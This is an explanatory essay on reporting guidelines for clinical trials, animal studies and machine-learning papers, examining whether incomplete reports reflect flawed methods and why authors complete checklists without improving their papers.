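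Checklist audits can also miss the most serious omissions, because an auditor who reads only the paper can't see events it leaves out. An auditor would need a fuller record to find them, such as a trial registry or a regulator's file. The article on the celecoxib trial CLASS gave ulcer figures for each group, so an auditor might well have marked harms as reported without knowing about the later data in the US regulator's files.

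### Why these items and not the others

Reporting harms, allocation concealment and sample size depends on decisions and records that the researchers made before or during the trial, whereas a background section can be written at any time from other people's papers. Sometimes an item is missing because there was nothing to report. Charles and colleagues mention the practice of adjusting the assumptions in a sample size calculation until the formula gives the number of patients available, which leaves authors with a calculation they would rather not explain. Clark, Fairhurst and Torgerson emailed the researchers behind 17 trials whose papers were unclear about allocation concealment. Nine replied, and two of the trials had used inadequate methods.

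Some authors may think the protocol covers the details. *Comparison of descriptions of allocation concealment in trial protocols* (2005) checked this in 102 trials that committees in Copenhagen and Frederiksberg had approved in 1994 and 1995. Even by loose criteria, 83 of the papers were unclear about concealment. Of the protocols for those 83 trials, 33 described an adequate method, one described an inadequate method and 49 were also unclear. *Sample size estimation practices in research protocols* cites a 2013 British study in which only 42% of protocols gave all the information needed to repeat the sample size calculation. Trial registries helped even less, since none of the 113 registered trials in the sample from Charles and colleagues had its sample size assumptions in the registry.

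Protocols may be better now, because they have had their own guideline, SPIRIT, since 2013. But readers have to find them, and only 2.2% of the papers that Srinivasan and colleagues audited included directions to the protocol. A separate design paper is easier to find, but of the 31 that Charles and colleagues identified with the sample-size data, 16 gave assumptions that differed from those in the main report.

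Lack of space explains the underreporting of harms better than that of allocation concealment or sample size. A full account of harms can need a large table and a page of text, while one sentence is enough for concealment ("a central telephone service gave the allocation after registering each patient") and one or two are enough for sample size. Extra space might not go to methods anyway. One author who answered the 2021 survey by Clark and colleagues remarked that authors could use a higher word limit to expand their discussion.

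The same survey suggests that many authors don't understand the concealment item. Most of those who answered the short questionnaire said they could not define allocation concealment, and some who answered the longer one seemed to confuse it with blinding. All five people who completed the longer questionnaire said they used CONSORT when writing up trials, yet none could list everything a paper should say about envelopes. Only 12 of the 94 authors invited replied, so the percentages mean little, but the confusion is striking because these people had just published a trial and were willing to answer questions about its methods. Confusion can't explain why papers leave out details of the sample size calculation, though, because any textbook lists the inputs and whoever did the calculation had to enter them.

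Authors also gain little by reporting these items. A good background section helps persuade an editor that the trial matters, while a frank account of allocation concealment or side effects gives reviewers something to criticise. Journals can change this, which fits the differences in reporting between them. In the audit by Dechartres and colleagues, concealment was unclear in 38.0% of trials in journals with an impact factor (a measure of how often a journal is cited) of 10 or more, and in 73.4% of trials in journals with no impact factor. But the most cited journals may also attract authors who would have reported concealment clearly anywhere.

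In the sample-size audit, 95% of the papers in leading journals included a calculation but only 53% gave every input, so the journals seem to have rewarded including a calculation more than making it useful. Direct requests to authors produced better results in the *BMJ Open* experiment, which checked eight items, including allocation concealment. Many authors evidently had the missing information but had left it out of the paper.

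## Complete reporting and sound methods are different things

When a paper doesn't explain how the researchers concealed the allocation, they may have done it properly without reporting it, or they may never have done it. The paper's completeness score is the same in both cases. Several teams have therefore checked trial protocols or researchers' accounts of what they did, to find out whether a missing detail usually means that a step was skipped or only that it wasn't reported.

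### Four kinds of paper

A trial can have sound or flawed methods, and its report can be clear or unclear. For allocation concealment, the four combinations look like this:

| | Clear report | Unclear report |
|---|---|---|
| Sound method | A central office gave out each allocation, and the paper describes this | A central office gave out each allocation, but the paper mentions only that patients were randomised |
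| Flawed method | The recruiting doctors held the allocation list, and the paper describes this | The recruiting doctors held the allocation list, but the paper mentions only that patients were randomised |

Methods can be sound or flawed, and reporting can be clear or unclear, and all four combinations exist. The Radiation Therapy Oncology Group, a network of cancer researchers in the United States and Canada, used a central office for all its large trials, but only 24 of 58 papers on those trials reported it. The other 34 left a sound method unclear. Alternate allocation, Altman's example, is a flawed method that authors can describe clearly. Two of the nine teams that replied to Clark, Fairhurst and Torgerson had used inadequate methods that their papers left unclear.

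Readers can't distinguish the two papers in the right-hand column, because their wording is the same. A successful reporting guideline moves papers from the right-hand column to the left. This helps readers even when a trial is flawed, because they can then give its results less weight, but it doesn't fix the trial.

### What protocols reveal

The figures for the cancer network come from *Bad reporting does not mean bad methods for randomised trials* (Soares, Daniels and colleagues, 2004). The researchers took all the closed phase III trials (large trials that compare treatments) that the network had run since 1968, and found 58 papers on 56 of them. They compared each paper with its protocol, and the network's statistical office then checked the data. The table gives the number of papers out of 58. Intention to treat means analysing patients in the group that chance assigned them to, even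 if they stopped the treatment.

| Method | Reported in the paper | Found in the paper or protocol | Done, according to the statistical office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allocation concealment | 24 | 58 | 58 |
| Sample size calculation | 9 | 40 | 44 |
| Expected difference stated in advance | 7 | 37 | 44 |
| Intention-to-treat analysis | 40 | – | 48 |
| Account of dropouts | 53 | – | 53 |

Some unreported methods had been used more often than others. All 34 papers that did not report allocation concealment came from trials that had concealed allocation. Of the 49 papers that did not report a sample size calculation, 35 came from trials that had done one and 14 (29%) came from trials that had not.

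The network was unusually good. Its own committees and the US National Cancer Institute had to approve each protocol before a trial could start. Handoll (2004), in *Quality of randomised controlled trials*, replied that an established, motivated and informed group is likely to run its trials well, and that methods are not good in every discipline. Soares and colleagues also warn that their sample may not represent trials in general. Two of them worked in the network's statistical unit, so the unit was checking its own trials. This matters little for concealment, because the unit is unlikely to have wrongly recalled using a central office, but eight of the 48 intention-to-treat analyses are supported only by the unit's own account.

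Mhaskar, Djulbegovic and colleagues (2012), in *Published methodological quality of randomized controlled trials does not reflect the actual*, extended the comparison to 429 phase III trials from eight National Cancer Institute-sponsored groups and again found sound methods behind poor reports. The two studies aren't fully independent, since Soares, Kumar and Djulbegovic worked on both and the radiation network was probably one of the eight groups. A conference abstract on the same trials, *Impact of reported vs. actual methodological quality assessment on treatment effect size*, defines "actual" quality as whatever the team found in the protocol or the paper. Nobody observed the trials, so the study compares what researchers published with what they planned.

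Mhaskar's team then asked whether poorly reported trials exaggerate how well treatments work. Trials that reported concealment poorly had survival effects about 6% larger, and those that reported blinding poorly had effects about 24% larger. The team describes both as exaggeration, but the published ratios, 0.94 and 1.24, are on opposite sides of 1, so the direction of one of them is doubtful. When the team used the trials' actual quality instead, it found no link with effect size. This doesn't show that flawed methods are harmless, because if nearly all 429 trials had sound methods, there were few flawed ones to compare them with. The result does support the team's narrower conclusion that reviewers who estimate bias from reports alone can get misleading answers.

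Protocols are less reassuring outside these cancer groups. *Comparison of descriptions of allocation concealment in trial protocols* examined 102 Danish trials from 1994 and 1995. By the strict criteria, the papers for 96 of them were unclear about concealment. The protocols described an adequate method for 15 of those 96 trials (16%) and an inadequate method for one, and were unclear about the other 80.

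The 16% is a minimum, because trials with unclear protocols may still have concealed allocation. Between 33 and 82 of the 83 unclear trials (40% to 99%) did so by the looser criteria described earlier. When the protocol described a method, it was adequate in 33 of 34 cases, but researchers who wrote the method down beforehand had probably thought about it more than the others.

The same limit applies to blinding. *Reporting on blinding in trial protocols and corresponding publications was often inadequate* (Hróbjartsson, Pildal and colleagues, 2009) compared 73 protocols with the resulting papers. The same Danish committees had approved these protocols in the same two years. Both the protocols and the papers often described blinding inadequately, but they rarely contradicted each other. Checking a paper against its protocol will therefore seldom reveal a false claim about blinding, and the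 protocol often has too little detail to confirm a true one.

### What authors say when asked

Another way to find out is to ask the researchers who ran the trials. *An observational study found that authors of randomized controlled trials frequently use* covered 105 trials and got answers from researchers from 98 of them. For each safeguard, it looked at the papers that did not report whether the trial had used it, and calculated how many of those papers' authors said that it had.

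| Safeguard | Papers that did not report it either way | Of those, authors who said they had used it (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Allocation concealment | 55% | 96% (87% to 100%) |
| Blinding of patients | 26% | 20% (7% to 41%) |
| Blinding of health care providers | 64% | 65% (52% to 77%) |
| Blinding of data collectors | 84% | 65% (53% to 75%) |
| Blinding of outcome assessors | 83% | 79% (69% to 87%) |
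| Blinding of data analysts | 96% | 50% (40% to 60%) |

About 54 papers left concealment unclear, and for about 52 of them the researchers said they had concealed the allocation. Because the response rate was high, the missing trials could not change this result much. Even if all seven had been unclear and had failed to conceal the allocation, the share that concealed it would still be 85% (52 of 61).

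The answers are harder to trust. When a stranger asks researchers whether they used a safeguard that textbooks recommend, they have an obvious reason to say yes, and they may be remembering a trial from years before. Some may also misunderstand the question, as the survey by Clark and colleagues suggests.

However, the authors did not say yes to everything. Only a fifth of those whose papers did not mention blinding patients claimed to have done it, and half of those asked whether data analysts were blinded said no. This is some evidence that they answered honestly, but it is weaker than it seems. Readers can usually tell from the treatments whether patients were blinded, because a trial without a placebo can rarely hide which pill a patient takes, so a false yes would be easy to catch. People outside the trial cannot easily check whether a recruiter could see the next allocation, so the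 96% is best read as an upper estimate.

However, Soares and colleagues cite an earlier study that compared reports of 63 breast cancer trials with information from their investigators and concluded that faulty reports did reflect faulty methods. Trials run by well-organised cancer groups are clearly better than their papers suggest, but for an ordinary trial with an unclear report, the chance that the researchers concealed the allocation could be anywhere from about 40% to above 90%. These studies can't narrow that range much further.

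### Risk of bias in 176,620 trials

Papers often don't mention sound methods that researchers used, so a trend in what papers report may differ from the trend in how researchers run trials. This problem affects the largest study of methods over time, in which Vinkers and colleagues used RobotReviewer, a program trained on trial reports that people had already rated for risk of bias. For each of 176,620 trials, the program estimated the probability that the risk of bias was "high or unclear" on four points. The second and third columns below give the average probability in percent, so 50.9 does not mean that half of the trials were flawed.

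| Point assessed | 1990–1995 | 2010–2018 | Accuracy of the software | Accuracy of always giving the commoner answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence generation | 54.0 | 36.4 | 72.1% | 63.0% |
| Allocation concealment | 62.8 | 50.9 | 70.7% | 50.8% |
| Blinding of patients and staff | – | 56.9 | 74.8% | 66.0% |
| Blinding of outcome assessment | 56.6 | 51.8 | 62.7% | 53.2% |

The team measured accuracy by comparing the software with 63,327 human judgements from Cochrane reviews. (The 79.8% for blinding of patients and staff in the abstract is the share of high-or-unclear cases that the software identified.) The last column is calculated from the same judgements, and the software's accuracy was 9 to 20 points higher. Its kappa values were poor, at 0.25 to 0.43, but Vinkers and colleagues cite a study of 376 trials in which human raters reached only 0.40 to 0.42 with each other overall. Errors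 of this size would make a verdict on any one trial unreliable, but they distort a trend less, provided the software is wrong about as often in old papers as in new ones.

Average risk fell on three of the four points, but the software can't show how much of the fall came from better trials, because it puts a paper that doesn't mention concealment in the same category as one that describes a bad method. Suppose 60 of every 100 trials conceal the allocation properly in both 1995 and 2015. In 1995, half of the papers on properly concealed trials and half of the papers on the other trials describe what the researchers did. In 2015, all of them do. A perfect reader would rate 30 trials as low risk and 70 as high or unclear in 1995, and 60 and 40 in 2015. Measured risk would fall by 30 percentage points even though researchers ran their trials the same way.

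Checking the software against people doesn't solve this, because the Cochrane reviewers were mostly reading the same papers. Agreement between the software and the reviewers shows that its results are somewhat like those of people reading the papers.

Dechartres and colleagues separated trials at "unclear" risk of bias from those at "high" risk, which gives a better idea of what caused any improvement. In their audit, the share of trials with unclear sequence generation fell by 38 points, so better description must account for much of any improvement on that item. According to Vinkers and colleagues, the audit also found that methods improved.

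The exception is blinding of patients and staff, where the average risk of bias fell at first and then rose from 2000 onwards. If the software responded only to fuller description, this risk should have kept falling too. Vinkers and colleagues suggest it rose because researchers were running more trials of non-drug treatments and more trials under everyday conditions. Blinding is often impossible in such trials, since patients know, for example, whether they had physiotherapy. So the software seems to detect real changes in how researchers run trials, at least where authors describe what they did.

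### Does having to report a method change it?

Researchers who expect to report how they concealed treatment allocation have a reason to use a sound method. If this reason often changes what they do, reporting guidelines could improve how studies are done as well as how they are reported. Soares and colleagues thought it reasonable to expect this of CONSORT, because its checklist includes much of what a good trial needs.

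The evidence from Soares and colleagues doesn't show reporting guidelines improving methods, because the cancer network they studied had concealed allocation in its trials since 1968, long before CONSORT existed. They suggest that a 1980 report on patient registration and bias may have made such networks especially aware of these problems. The network's researchers knew how to run a trial but had not learned that they needed to describe how they ran it.

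The main objection to the argument is that most journals ask for a checklist at submission or revision, after the research is over. In the *PLOS ONE* experiment, the request led more authors to report whether they had randomly assigned their animals, but it came too late to change how the animals were assigned. The compulsory checklist at the *Nature* journals also came late, at revision, and many authors answered its question on blinding by stating that they had not blinded anyone.

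Admitting in print that an experiment was not blinded might lead a laboratory to blind its next one. Testing this would require following the same laboratories from one paper to the next, or checking trial records from before and after a journal's rule took effect, such as the logs of the office that gave out the allocations. Comparing protocols would be easier, but researchers may only have learned to write fuller ones. None of the studies described so far followed laboratories or checked such records, so the effect on conduct remains plausible but unproven.

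Trial registration is the most encouraging case, because a journal rule changed what researchers did. Authors can't get a registration number by wording a paper better. According to Vinkers and colleagues, the share of trials with one rose from 0.4% in 1990–1995 to 47% in 2010–2018. They write that, despite two decades of calls for registration, it increased substantially only around 2004, when an international committee of medical editors made it a condition of publication. But unlike a checklist that authors receive with the revision letter, this rule required researchers to act before enrolling patients, and they risked losing publication if they didn't.

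### When a checklist becomes a quality score

Systematic reviewers have to decide how far to trust each trial. CONSORT's developers warn against using their reporting checklist to grade trials for this purpose, because a trial would earn points for describing a method whether or not the method was any good.

Suppose a review includes two trials of a drug that has no effect. The sound trial assigned patients through a central telephone service and blinded everyone, but its report is short. In the flawed trial, the recruiting doctors held the allocation list and nobody was blinded, and the report describes all of this openly.

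| Item | Sound trial, short paper | Flawed trial, full paper |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Yes | Yes |
| Objectives | Yes | Yes |
| Eligibility criteria | Yes | Yes |
| Treatment details | Yes | Yes |
| Flow of participants | Yes | Yes |
| Sample size and its inputs | No | Yes |
| Sequence generation | No | Yes |
| Allocation concealment | No | Yes (the recruiting doctors held the list) |
| Who was blinded | No | Yes (nobody) |
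| Funding | No | No |
| Completeness | 50% | 90% |

The flawed trial wins by 40 points. It also gets credit on allocation concealment for describing the very thing that ruined it.

The scores can change a review's conclusion. Suppose each trial has 500 patients per group, and a quarter of both groups die in the sound trial (125 and 125). In the flawed trial, doctors steer patients as in the earlier example, so 22% of the drug group and 28% of the control group die (110 and 140). A reviewer who excludes trials scoring below 60% keeps only the flawed one and concludes that the drug prevents about a fifth of deaths. Pooling both trials gives 235 deaths against 265, or 11% fewer. Only the sound trial correctly shows that the drug has no effect.

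*The quality of reporting might not reflect the quality* (2012) noted that systematic reviews had appraised the same randomised trials differently, and gave the quality of the trial reports as one possible reason. *Inconsistency in the items included in tools used in general health research* (Armijo-Olivo, Fuentes and colleagues, 2013) compared the tools researchers use to rate trials and found that they include different items. A trial's total score therefore depends partly on which tool the reviewer chose.

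With tools for assessing bias, reviewers instead judge whether a study's methods would have kept bias out. Cochrane's original tool had seven domains, including the four that Vinkers and colleagues used, and reviewers rated each one as low, high or unclear risk. If a paper reported that doctors held the allocation list, reviewers rated that domain high risk. The background section didn't count toward any rating. Because each domain had its own rating, a good description of sequence generation couldn't make up for an open allocation list.

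In the example, a reviewer using such a tool would rate the flawed trial as high risk on concealment and the sound one as unclear. This is much better than the checklist's ranking, but the sound trial still gets no credit for what its authors left out. Mhaskar and colleagues point out that Cochrane's assessments also rely on what papers report. In a commentary published with the study of the cancer network, del Giglio and Costa worry that reviewers who did not check protocols may have excluded some good trials.

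The defence is that reviewers have little else to go on. Moher, Hopewell and colleagues (2010) argue in *CONSORT 2010 Explanation and Elaboration* that without transparent reporting, readers can't judge whether a trial's findings are reliable. They also cite evidence that inadequate reporting and design are associated with biased estimates of treatment effects, though Mhaskar's results cast doubt on the association with reporting. A reviewer with 40 old trials may be unable to get missing details because the authors have moved, retired or lost their records. Giving unclear papers the benefit of the doubt would also reward authors who don't disclose a bad method.

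This justifies caution about unclear trials, but not treating them as flawed. Suppose 20 trials in a review are unclear about concealment. If 90% concealed the allocation, excluding all 20 discards 18 sound trials to avoid two flawed ones. If only 40% did, it discards eight sound trials to avoid 12 flawed ones, which many reviewers would accept. Either figure is consistent with the protocol and author studies, so the reviewer needs information about these particular trials. Soares and colleagues recommend reading protocols and contacting the researchers. Where neither is possible, the reviewer can pool the trials with and without the unclear ones and publish both results.

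## Why authors complete checklists without changing the paper

*Trials*, *BMJ Open* and *PLOS ONE* publish authors' completed checklists alongside their papers, so anyone can compare what authors said they had reported with what they did report. For example, a reader who can't tell from a paper how the researchers concealed the allocation could look at its checklist.

### Claims on the form and text in the paper

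In *Are CONSORT checklists submitted by authors adequately reflecting what information is actually reported*, Blanco, Biggane and Cobo (2018) examined the checklists for 12 randomly selected trials published in three journals in 2016 and early 2017. Six of the trials needed a CONSORT extension, for example because they randomised whole groups of people, but none of the six had used it. The other six had the right checklist, but when the team compared it with the paper on six items that matter for judging bias, the two matched completely for only one trial.

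That test was strict, because a paper failed if the information was somewhere other than the place given on the form, and page numbers shift during review and typesetting. With only six papers, the true share of full matches could also be anywhere from under 1% to 64%. But the worst mismatches, on sequence generation and allocation concealment, were about content. In one trial, the authors claimed on the form to have described concealment. The paper said that two researchers had made a card for each possible order of the tests and picked one blindly for each participant. A reader can't tell from this whether the pick always came before the treatment, or how the researchers kept the result hidden.

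Other small samples show the same problem. The manuscripts in the *BMJ Open* experiment came with completed checklists but lacked many of the items checked. *Reporting of 3Rs Approaches in Preclinical Animal Experimental Studies* examined 250 animal studies from 2018, of which 18 claimed to comply with ARRIVE. None came close to reporting everything. Three included a checklist, but their authors had marked important details, such as the animals' health, as "not relevant" or left them out.

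### Twenty manuscripts before and after a checklist

These comparisons can't show whether filling in the checklist had already prompted authors to improve the paper. *GoodReports* (Struthers, Harwood and colleagues, 2021) could check this by comparing the version of each manuscript uploaded to an automated checker with the version then submitted to *BMJ Open*. The checker was optional and sent authors to GoodReports.org, a website from the UK EQUATOR Centre that asks them about their study, suggests a guideline and gives them its checklist to fill in.

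The sample came from six days of submissions in May 2018. Of 69 authors who had used the checker, 20 submitted a suitable checklist from GoodReports. Five of those 20 had added information to their methods sections, which raised the share of items reported in the five from 63% to 74%, or by 11.3 points before rounding. The other 15 added nothing, so:

Average gain = (5 × 11.3 + 15 × 0) ÷ 20 = 2.8 percentage points

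This agrees with the published averages for all 20 manuscripts, 57% before and 60% after. Six of the 11 items that changed were improvements in one trial protocol. The other 19 manuscripts gained an average of 1.7 points.

The pilot had no control group, and some authors might have made the same additions in a last read-through. Still, the result is close to the 2.7 points in the randomised *PLOS ONE* trial.

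The published counts for each manuscript also allow a split between protocols, which set out a study's plan, and everything else.

| Manuscripts | Number | Added information | Items reported before | Items reported after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocols | 7 | 3 | 69% | 75% |
| Other manuscripts | 13 | 2 | 51% | 52% |

Researchers writing a protocol can often still decide how to handle their data, but once a study is finished they can only report what they did. That could explain the split, but with so few manuscripts the split could easily be chance.

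The website may have improved checklist submission more than it improved the papers. *BMJ Open* staff had to chase a missing checklist from 14% of authors who used the checker, compared with 30% of those who did not, although authors who choose to use it may be better organised anyway.

Authors were much more positive. In a survey of the site's users, 198 of 267 (74%) said they had changed their manuscript after using the checklist. Some may have changed sections that the assessors did not read, since the pilot covered only titles and methods, and others may have counted changes prompted by the checker's formatting advice. Only 623 of the 10,729 people invited answered any of the survey, so the respondents were an unusually willing group. Surveys of this kind are therefore poor evidence that a checklist improves papers.

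### What authors say about guidelines

Interviews and written comments are more useful for explaining the gap. Harwood, Albury and colleagues (2026), in *What influences whether researchers adhere to healthcare reporting guidelines successfully?*, combined 18 studies of researchers' experiences with 12 guidelines. They labelled each sentence of the studies' findings and grouped the labels into themes, a method called thematic synthesis.

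They found 12 themes. Four concern finding and understanding the guidance: researchers misread it, don't know it exists, can't tell which studies it covers, or fill in the checklist without reading the longer paper that explains it. Another four concern effort. Using a guideline takes work, researchers may need to follow several at once, the format may not suit the task, and the guidance helps beginners most but is hardest for them to use. The other four are researchers' reasons for using guidelines, their wish for advice on study design, items they can't report, and the need for updates.

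Several comments describe how authors can complete the form but leave the paper incomplete. One user of STROBE had never known an editor or reviewer to challenge a claim that a paper met every item, and called the form "additional administrative busywork without really improving the research". Authors can also fill in the form honestly but incorrectly. In a trial of draft guidance for reports on improving health care, researchers said they had fully used an item, but their texts showed that they had often misunderstood it.

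Some authors who tested a revision of ARRIVE put information on the checklist instead of in the paper because they were short of space or thought the detail obvious. They also used the checklist to disclose that they had not randomised or blinded the experiment. Authors can't always add a missing item to the paper. Some acupuncture researchers said that editors or reviewers had asked them to cut much of the text they had written to follow a guideline. One researcher worried that strict wording might "force people to lie/mislead by asking a question they cannot answer".

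The synthesis can't show which of these reasons is most common. Many of the studies relied on a free-text box in a survey, and the team chose not to rank themes by frequency because the questions asked would have biased the ranking. The searches date from 2021 and early 2022, and most participants whose country is known were from Western countries. The pilot's user survey is among the 18 studies, so the two sources overlap. All but one of the synthesis's authors are affiliated with EQUATOR, which promotes guidelines, though this makes the long list of complaints they report more credible.

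### Hundreds of guidelines and few people to check them

The number of guidelines adds to authors' work. *What Affects Authors' and Editors' Use of Reporting Guidelines?* (Fuller, Pearson and colleagues, 2015) put the number at over 200, and EQUATOR's database held over 400 by 2021 and over 600 by 2026. Each new guideline may suit its own field better, but it also makes the right one harder to find. Even with only 16 checklists on offer, the GoodReports questionnaire gave the wrong advice for 27 of 100 manuscripts.

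Specialists also have trouble with reporting guidelines. Harwood's team, which works mainly at EQUATOR centres, was unsure which guideline to use for its own synthesis. It chose one from psychology, but an editor then insisted on another, parts of which the team found confusing. Neither guideline came with a ready-made checklist.

Filling in a checklist is fairly quick. Five experienced researchers who tested *ENLIGHT*, a checklist for laboratory studies of how light affects the body, took 22 minutes on average. Checking a completed checklist also takes staff time. *The MDAR (Materials Design Analysis Reporting) Framework for transparent reporting* (Macleod, Collings and colleagues, 2021) tested a 42-item checklist for life-science papers at 13 journals and publishing platforms. Staff took 24 minutes per manuscript on average, so a journal that checked 1,000 manuscripts a year would need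 about 400 hours. Blanco's checks at *BMJ Open* took much longer, but he also wrote requests to the authors. Only 15 of the 42 MDAR items were relevant to more than half of the 289 manuscripts, but 80% of the 211 authors who responded found the checklist at least somewhat helpful.

Few journals seem to assign anyone to compare the completed checklist with the manuscript. For *A survey exploring biomedical editors’ perceptions of editorial interventions to improve adherence*, Blanco, Hren and colleagues (2019) invited 99 editors and got 24 complete responses, covering 19 journals. Eleven of the journals required a completed checklist. Four of those asked reviewers to use it, and one had a trained editor assess completeness before the first decision. In at least six of the 11, as far as the answers show, nobody had to compare the checklist with the manuscript. Ordinary journals probably do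 less, since these editors were chosen for their knowledge of the subject.

The editors rated requiring a checklist as the easiest of nine measures to implement. They rated a check by trained staff as the most effective, but hard to pay for. The team suspects that journals chose the common measures because they were feasible. *Guidelines for Reporting Medical Research* similarly complains that neither editors nor reviewers want full responsibility for checking.

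### The case against the form, and the replies

This evidence supports a strong case against checklists. Most authors get the form after the study is over and the manuscript is finished. By then, details that nobody recorded can't be recovered, and an author who does have the information must reopen a text that every co-author has approved. Entering a page number is easier and usually has the same result, because nobody compares the form with the paper. The paper then looks more rigorous than it is. Blanco, Biggane and Cobo suggest that a completed checklist may falsely reassure editors and reviewers. If so, they could miss omissions they would otherwise have caught. If a journal does ask reviewers to check the form, they have less time to judge the research.

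The false-reassurance argument has the least support. In the *PLOS ONE* trial, papers became slightly more complete when authors had to submit a checklist. They should have become less complete if checklists made editors careless about missing items. The trial did not measure whether reviewers paid less attention to other problems, such as a poor choice of statistical test.

Defenders of reporting guidelines reply that journals introduce them badly. Developers intended researchers to use the guidelines while writing, but the form journals require at submission only summarizes guidance that many authors never read. In the synthesis, researchers who used a guideline early described it as a regular habit, while those who first encountered it at submission used words like "arduous". But the early users may have been keener on guidelines to begin with.

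Publishing a completed checklist exposes an omission only to someone who checks it against the paper, and few readers will do that. Macleod and colleagues suggest that a journal short of staff could publish authors' checklists without monitoring them, which would make authors more accountable and help readers. But *Trials*, *BMJ Open* and *PLOS ONE* were already publishing the checklists when Blanco, Biggane and Cobo found mismatches between them and the papers.

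The defenders' best argument may be that small gains take little time. The *PLOS ONE* request raised reporting by about 2.5 percentage points across 38 parts, or roughly one more part per paper. If the ARRIVE form takes as long as *ENLIGHT* took its testers, that part took an author about 22 minutes. At *BMJ Open*, 87 minutes of checking produced 1.4 more items, or about an hour each. The form therefore takes less time per item, even if authors need twice as long as the testers did. But the clearest gain at *PLOS ONE* was in details of how the animals were kept, while the *BMJ Open* check targeted items that help readers judge bias, so the extra time it takes may be better spent.

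### What would settle the dispute

Researchers could test which side is right by giving a random half of ordinary authors the guideline when they plan a study, then scoring the published papers. If poor delivery is the problem, completeness should rise by much more than the two or three points that late forms achieve. If authors leave items out because reporting them brings no reward, early guidance should do little better than late forms. None of the studies described so far has run this test. COBWEB was tried only on supervised students, and too few authors finished the GRReaT trial to give an answer.

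In the *BMJ Open* experiment, authors added missing items at revision in response to specific requests, although Struthers and colleagues conclude from their pilot that submission, an earlier stage, is probably too late for guidance. So neither timing nor missing records can be the whole explanation.

### Moving the guidance earlier

Protocols are the obvious place to start, and trials and systematic reviews already have guidelines for them. Few exist for other study designs, so for now Struthers and colleagues planned to direct people writing those protocols to the guideline for the finished study. They also suggest reaching authors through funding applications and through registered reports, a format in which a journal reviews the plan before the research begins. Macleod and colleagues propose that preprint servers collect completed checklists and pass them to journals with the manuscripts.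 These are still proposals, and the work described here includes no published results on whether they make papers more complete.

Researchers in the synthesis disagreed about whether guidelines should recommend particular methods. One who objected called STROBE a "procedural straightjacket". ARRIVE includes design advice for people still planning a study. Such advice can help at that stage, but it can also make an author who first sees it at submission afraid to admit having used a different method.

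Harwood and colleagues argue that focusing only on enforcement is short-sighted, because developers could fix many of the problems themselves by testing guidelines on users. EQUATOR's eight-page advice to developers, first published in 2010, has eight sentences on user feedback. Harwood's team has used its findings to redesign EQUATOR's website and guidelines, but the synthesis includes no results on whether authors now write more complete papers.

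## Reporting checklists in machine-learning research papers

Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, which review whole papers after a fixed deadline. The main conferences require a reporting checklist with each paper and can reject papers that lack one. This rule is stricter than the one in the *PLOS ONE* trial, where staff let manuscripts through without a checklist after a second request.

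Poor reporting makes machine-learning papers harder to replicate. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues, 2020) cites an attempt to replicate 255 papers, which succeeded for 63.5% of them. The success rate was 85% when the original authors helped and 4% when they did not reply. Authors who trusted their own results may have been more willing to help, but the gap suggests that many papers left out details the authors knew.

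### The rules in 2026

NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires authors to complete the checklist in its paper template. Authors include it at the end of the PDF, both when they submit and in the final version of an accepted paper, and it doesn't count towards the nine-page limit. NeurIPS says it will reject papers that lack the checklist without reviewing them.

The 2024 version had 15 questions, including whether the paper discusses its limitations, gives access to code and data, reports error bars, states the computing resources used, and discusses possible harms to society. Authors answer "yes", "no" or "not applicable" and justify each answer. Reviewers can see the answers. In its handbook, the conference invites reviewers to use the checklist as a tool and reminds them that a "no" is typically not grounds for rejection, which gives authors less reason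 to hide an omission.

ACL Rolling Review, a reviewing system shared by conferences on language processing, has its own checklist of 23 questions. An author who answers "yes" must name the section of the paper with the information, and one who answers "no" must explain why or supply what is missing. Reviewers count the checklist as one factor in their evaluation. The organisers reject papers without review if the authors systematically fail to name sections or give explanations.

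Software can check that a checklist is present, but someone has to read the paper to judge whether a "yes" is true. Authors also usually first see the checklist when they are writing up. NeurIPS (2022) encouraged them to look at it early because doing so would probably improve their research, but the checklist is due with the finished paper.

### Code sharing before and after 2019

In 2019, NeurIPS introduced a checklist, a policy that expected but did not require researchers to share code for accepted papers on new algorithms, and a challenge in which volunteers tried to reproduce accepted papers. Pineau and colleagues compared code sharing at NeurIPS that year with the year before and with ICML, another large machine-learning conference.

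| Conference | Policy on code | Submissions with code | Final papers with code |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2018 | Authors may include it | – | Under 50% |
| ICML 2019 | Highly encouraged | 36% | 67% |
| NeurIPS 2019 | Expected, not required | 40% | 74.4% |

This before-and-after comparison covers only two points in time, so it can't separate the effects of the three measures from each other or from a background trend. ICML reached 67% in the same year with a code policy and adopted a version of the checklist only in 2020, which suggests that the checklist was not the main cause. Pineau and colleagues say that they have no conclusive evidence that the programme improved the papers.

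One answer on the form, whether the submission included code, was checked against reviewers' reports. About 40% of submissions claimed to include code, and at least one reviewer confirmed it for 71.5% of those. If the reviewers were right, the true share was about 29%. But some reviewers may have missed a link, and others may have copied the author's answer without checking. Reviewers noted code in 5,298 cases but opened it in only 2,255 (43%).

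The "not applicable" option also hid omissions. For 36% of submissions, authors answered that error bars did not apply, although only 9% of submissions were mainly theoretical. Some experiments don't need error bars, but probably not enough to explain the gap. Auditors of animal studies found that some authors also marked relevant ARRIVE items as "not relevant".

NeurIPS introduced a broader checklist in 2021, so the 2019 answers describe an earlier form.

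### What 10,405 checklists show about acceptance

Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed the checklists from 10,405 submissions to four language-processing conferences in 2020 and 2021. The checklist had up to 19 items, such as the number of parameters in each model and how the researchers chose its settings. Authors had to fill it in but did not have to put any of the information in the paper.

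Papers with more "yes" answers were more likely to be accepted, but the difference per answer was small. Across all items, the acceptance rate was 0.9 percentage points above the average for papers with a "yes" and 0.7 points below it for papers with a "no". At the two conferences with reviewers' scores, papers that claimed to link to code scored 0.30 higher for reproducibility, on a scale from 1 to 5, than papers that did not, but the two groups had nearly the same acceptance rate.

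These comparisons are based on declared use, so part of the difference may come from more careful authors, as with systematic reviews that cite PRISMA. Acceptance also varied with the kind of research. Papers with newly collected data had an acceptance rate 5.1 percentage points lower than the rest, and describing the data collection did not remove the disadvantage.

Papers with "yes" to every item were accepted less often than the trend predicted. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some authors ticked every box without thinking. New data may also help explain the result. One item applies only to papers with new data, so authors who answered "yes" throughout were claiming to have collected some. Papers with new data were accepted less often, so if those claims were true, these papers would have done worse anyway.

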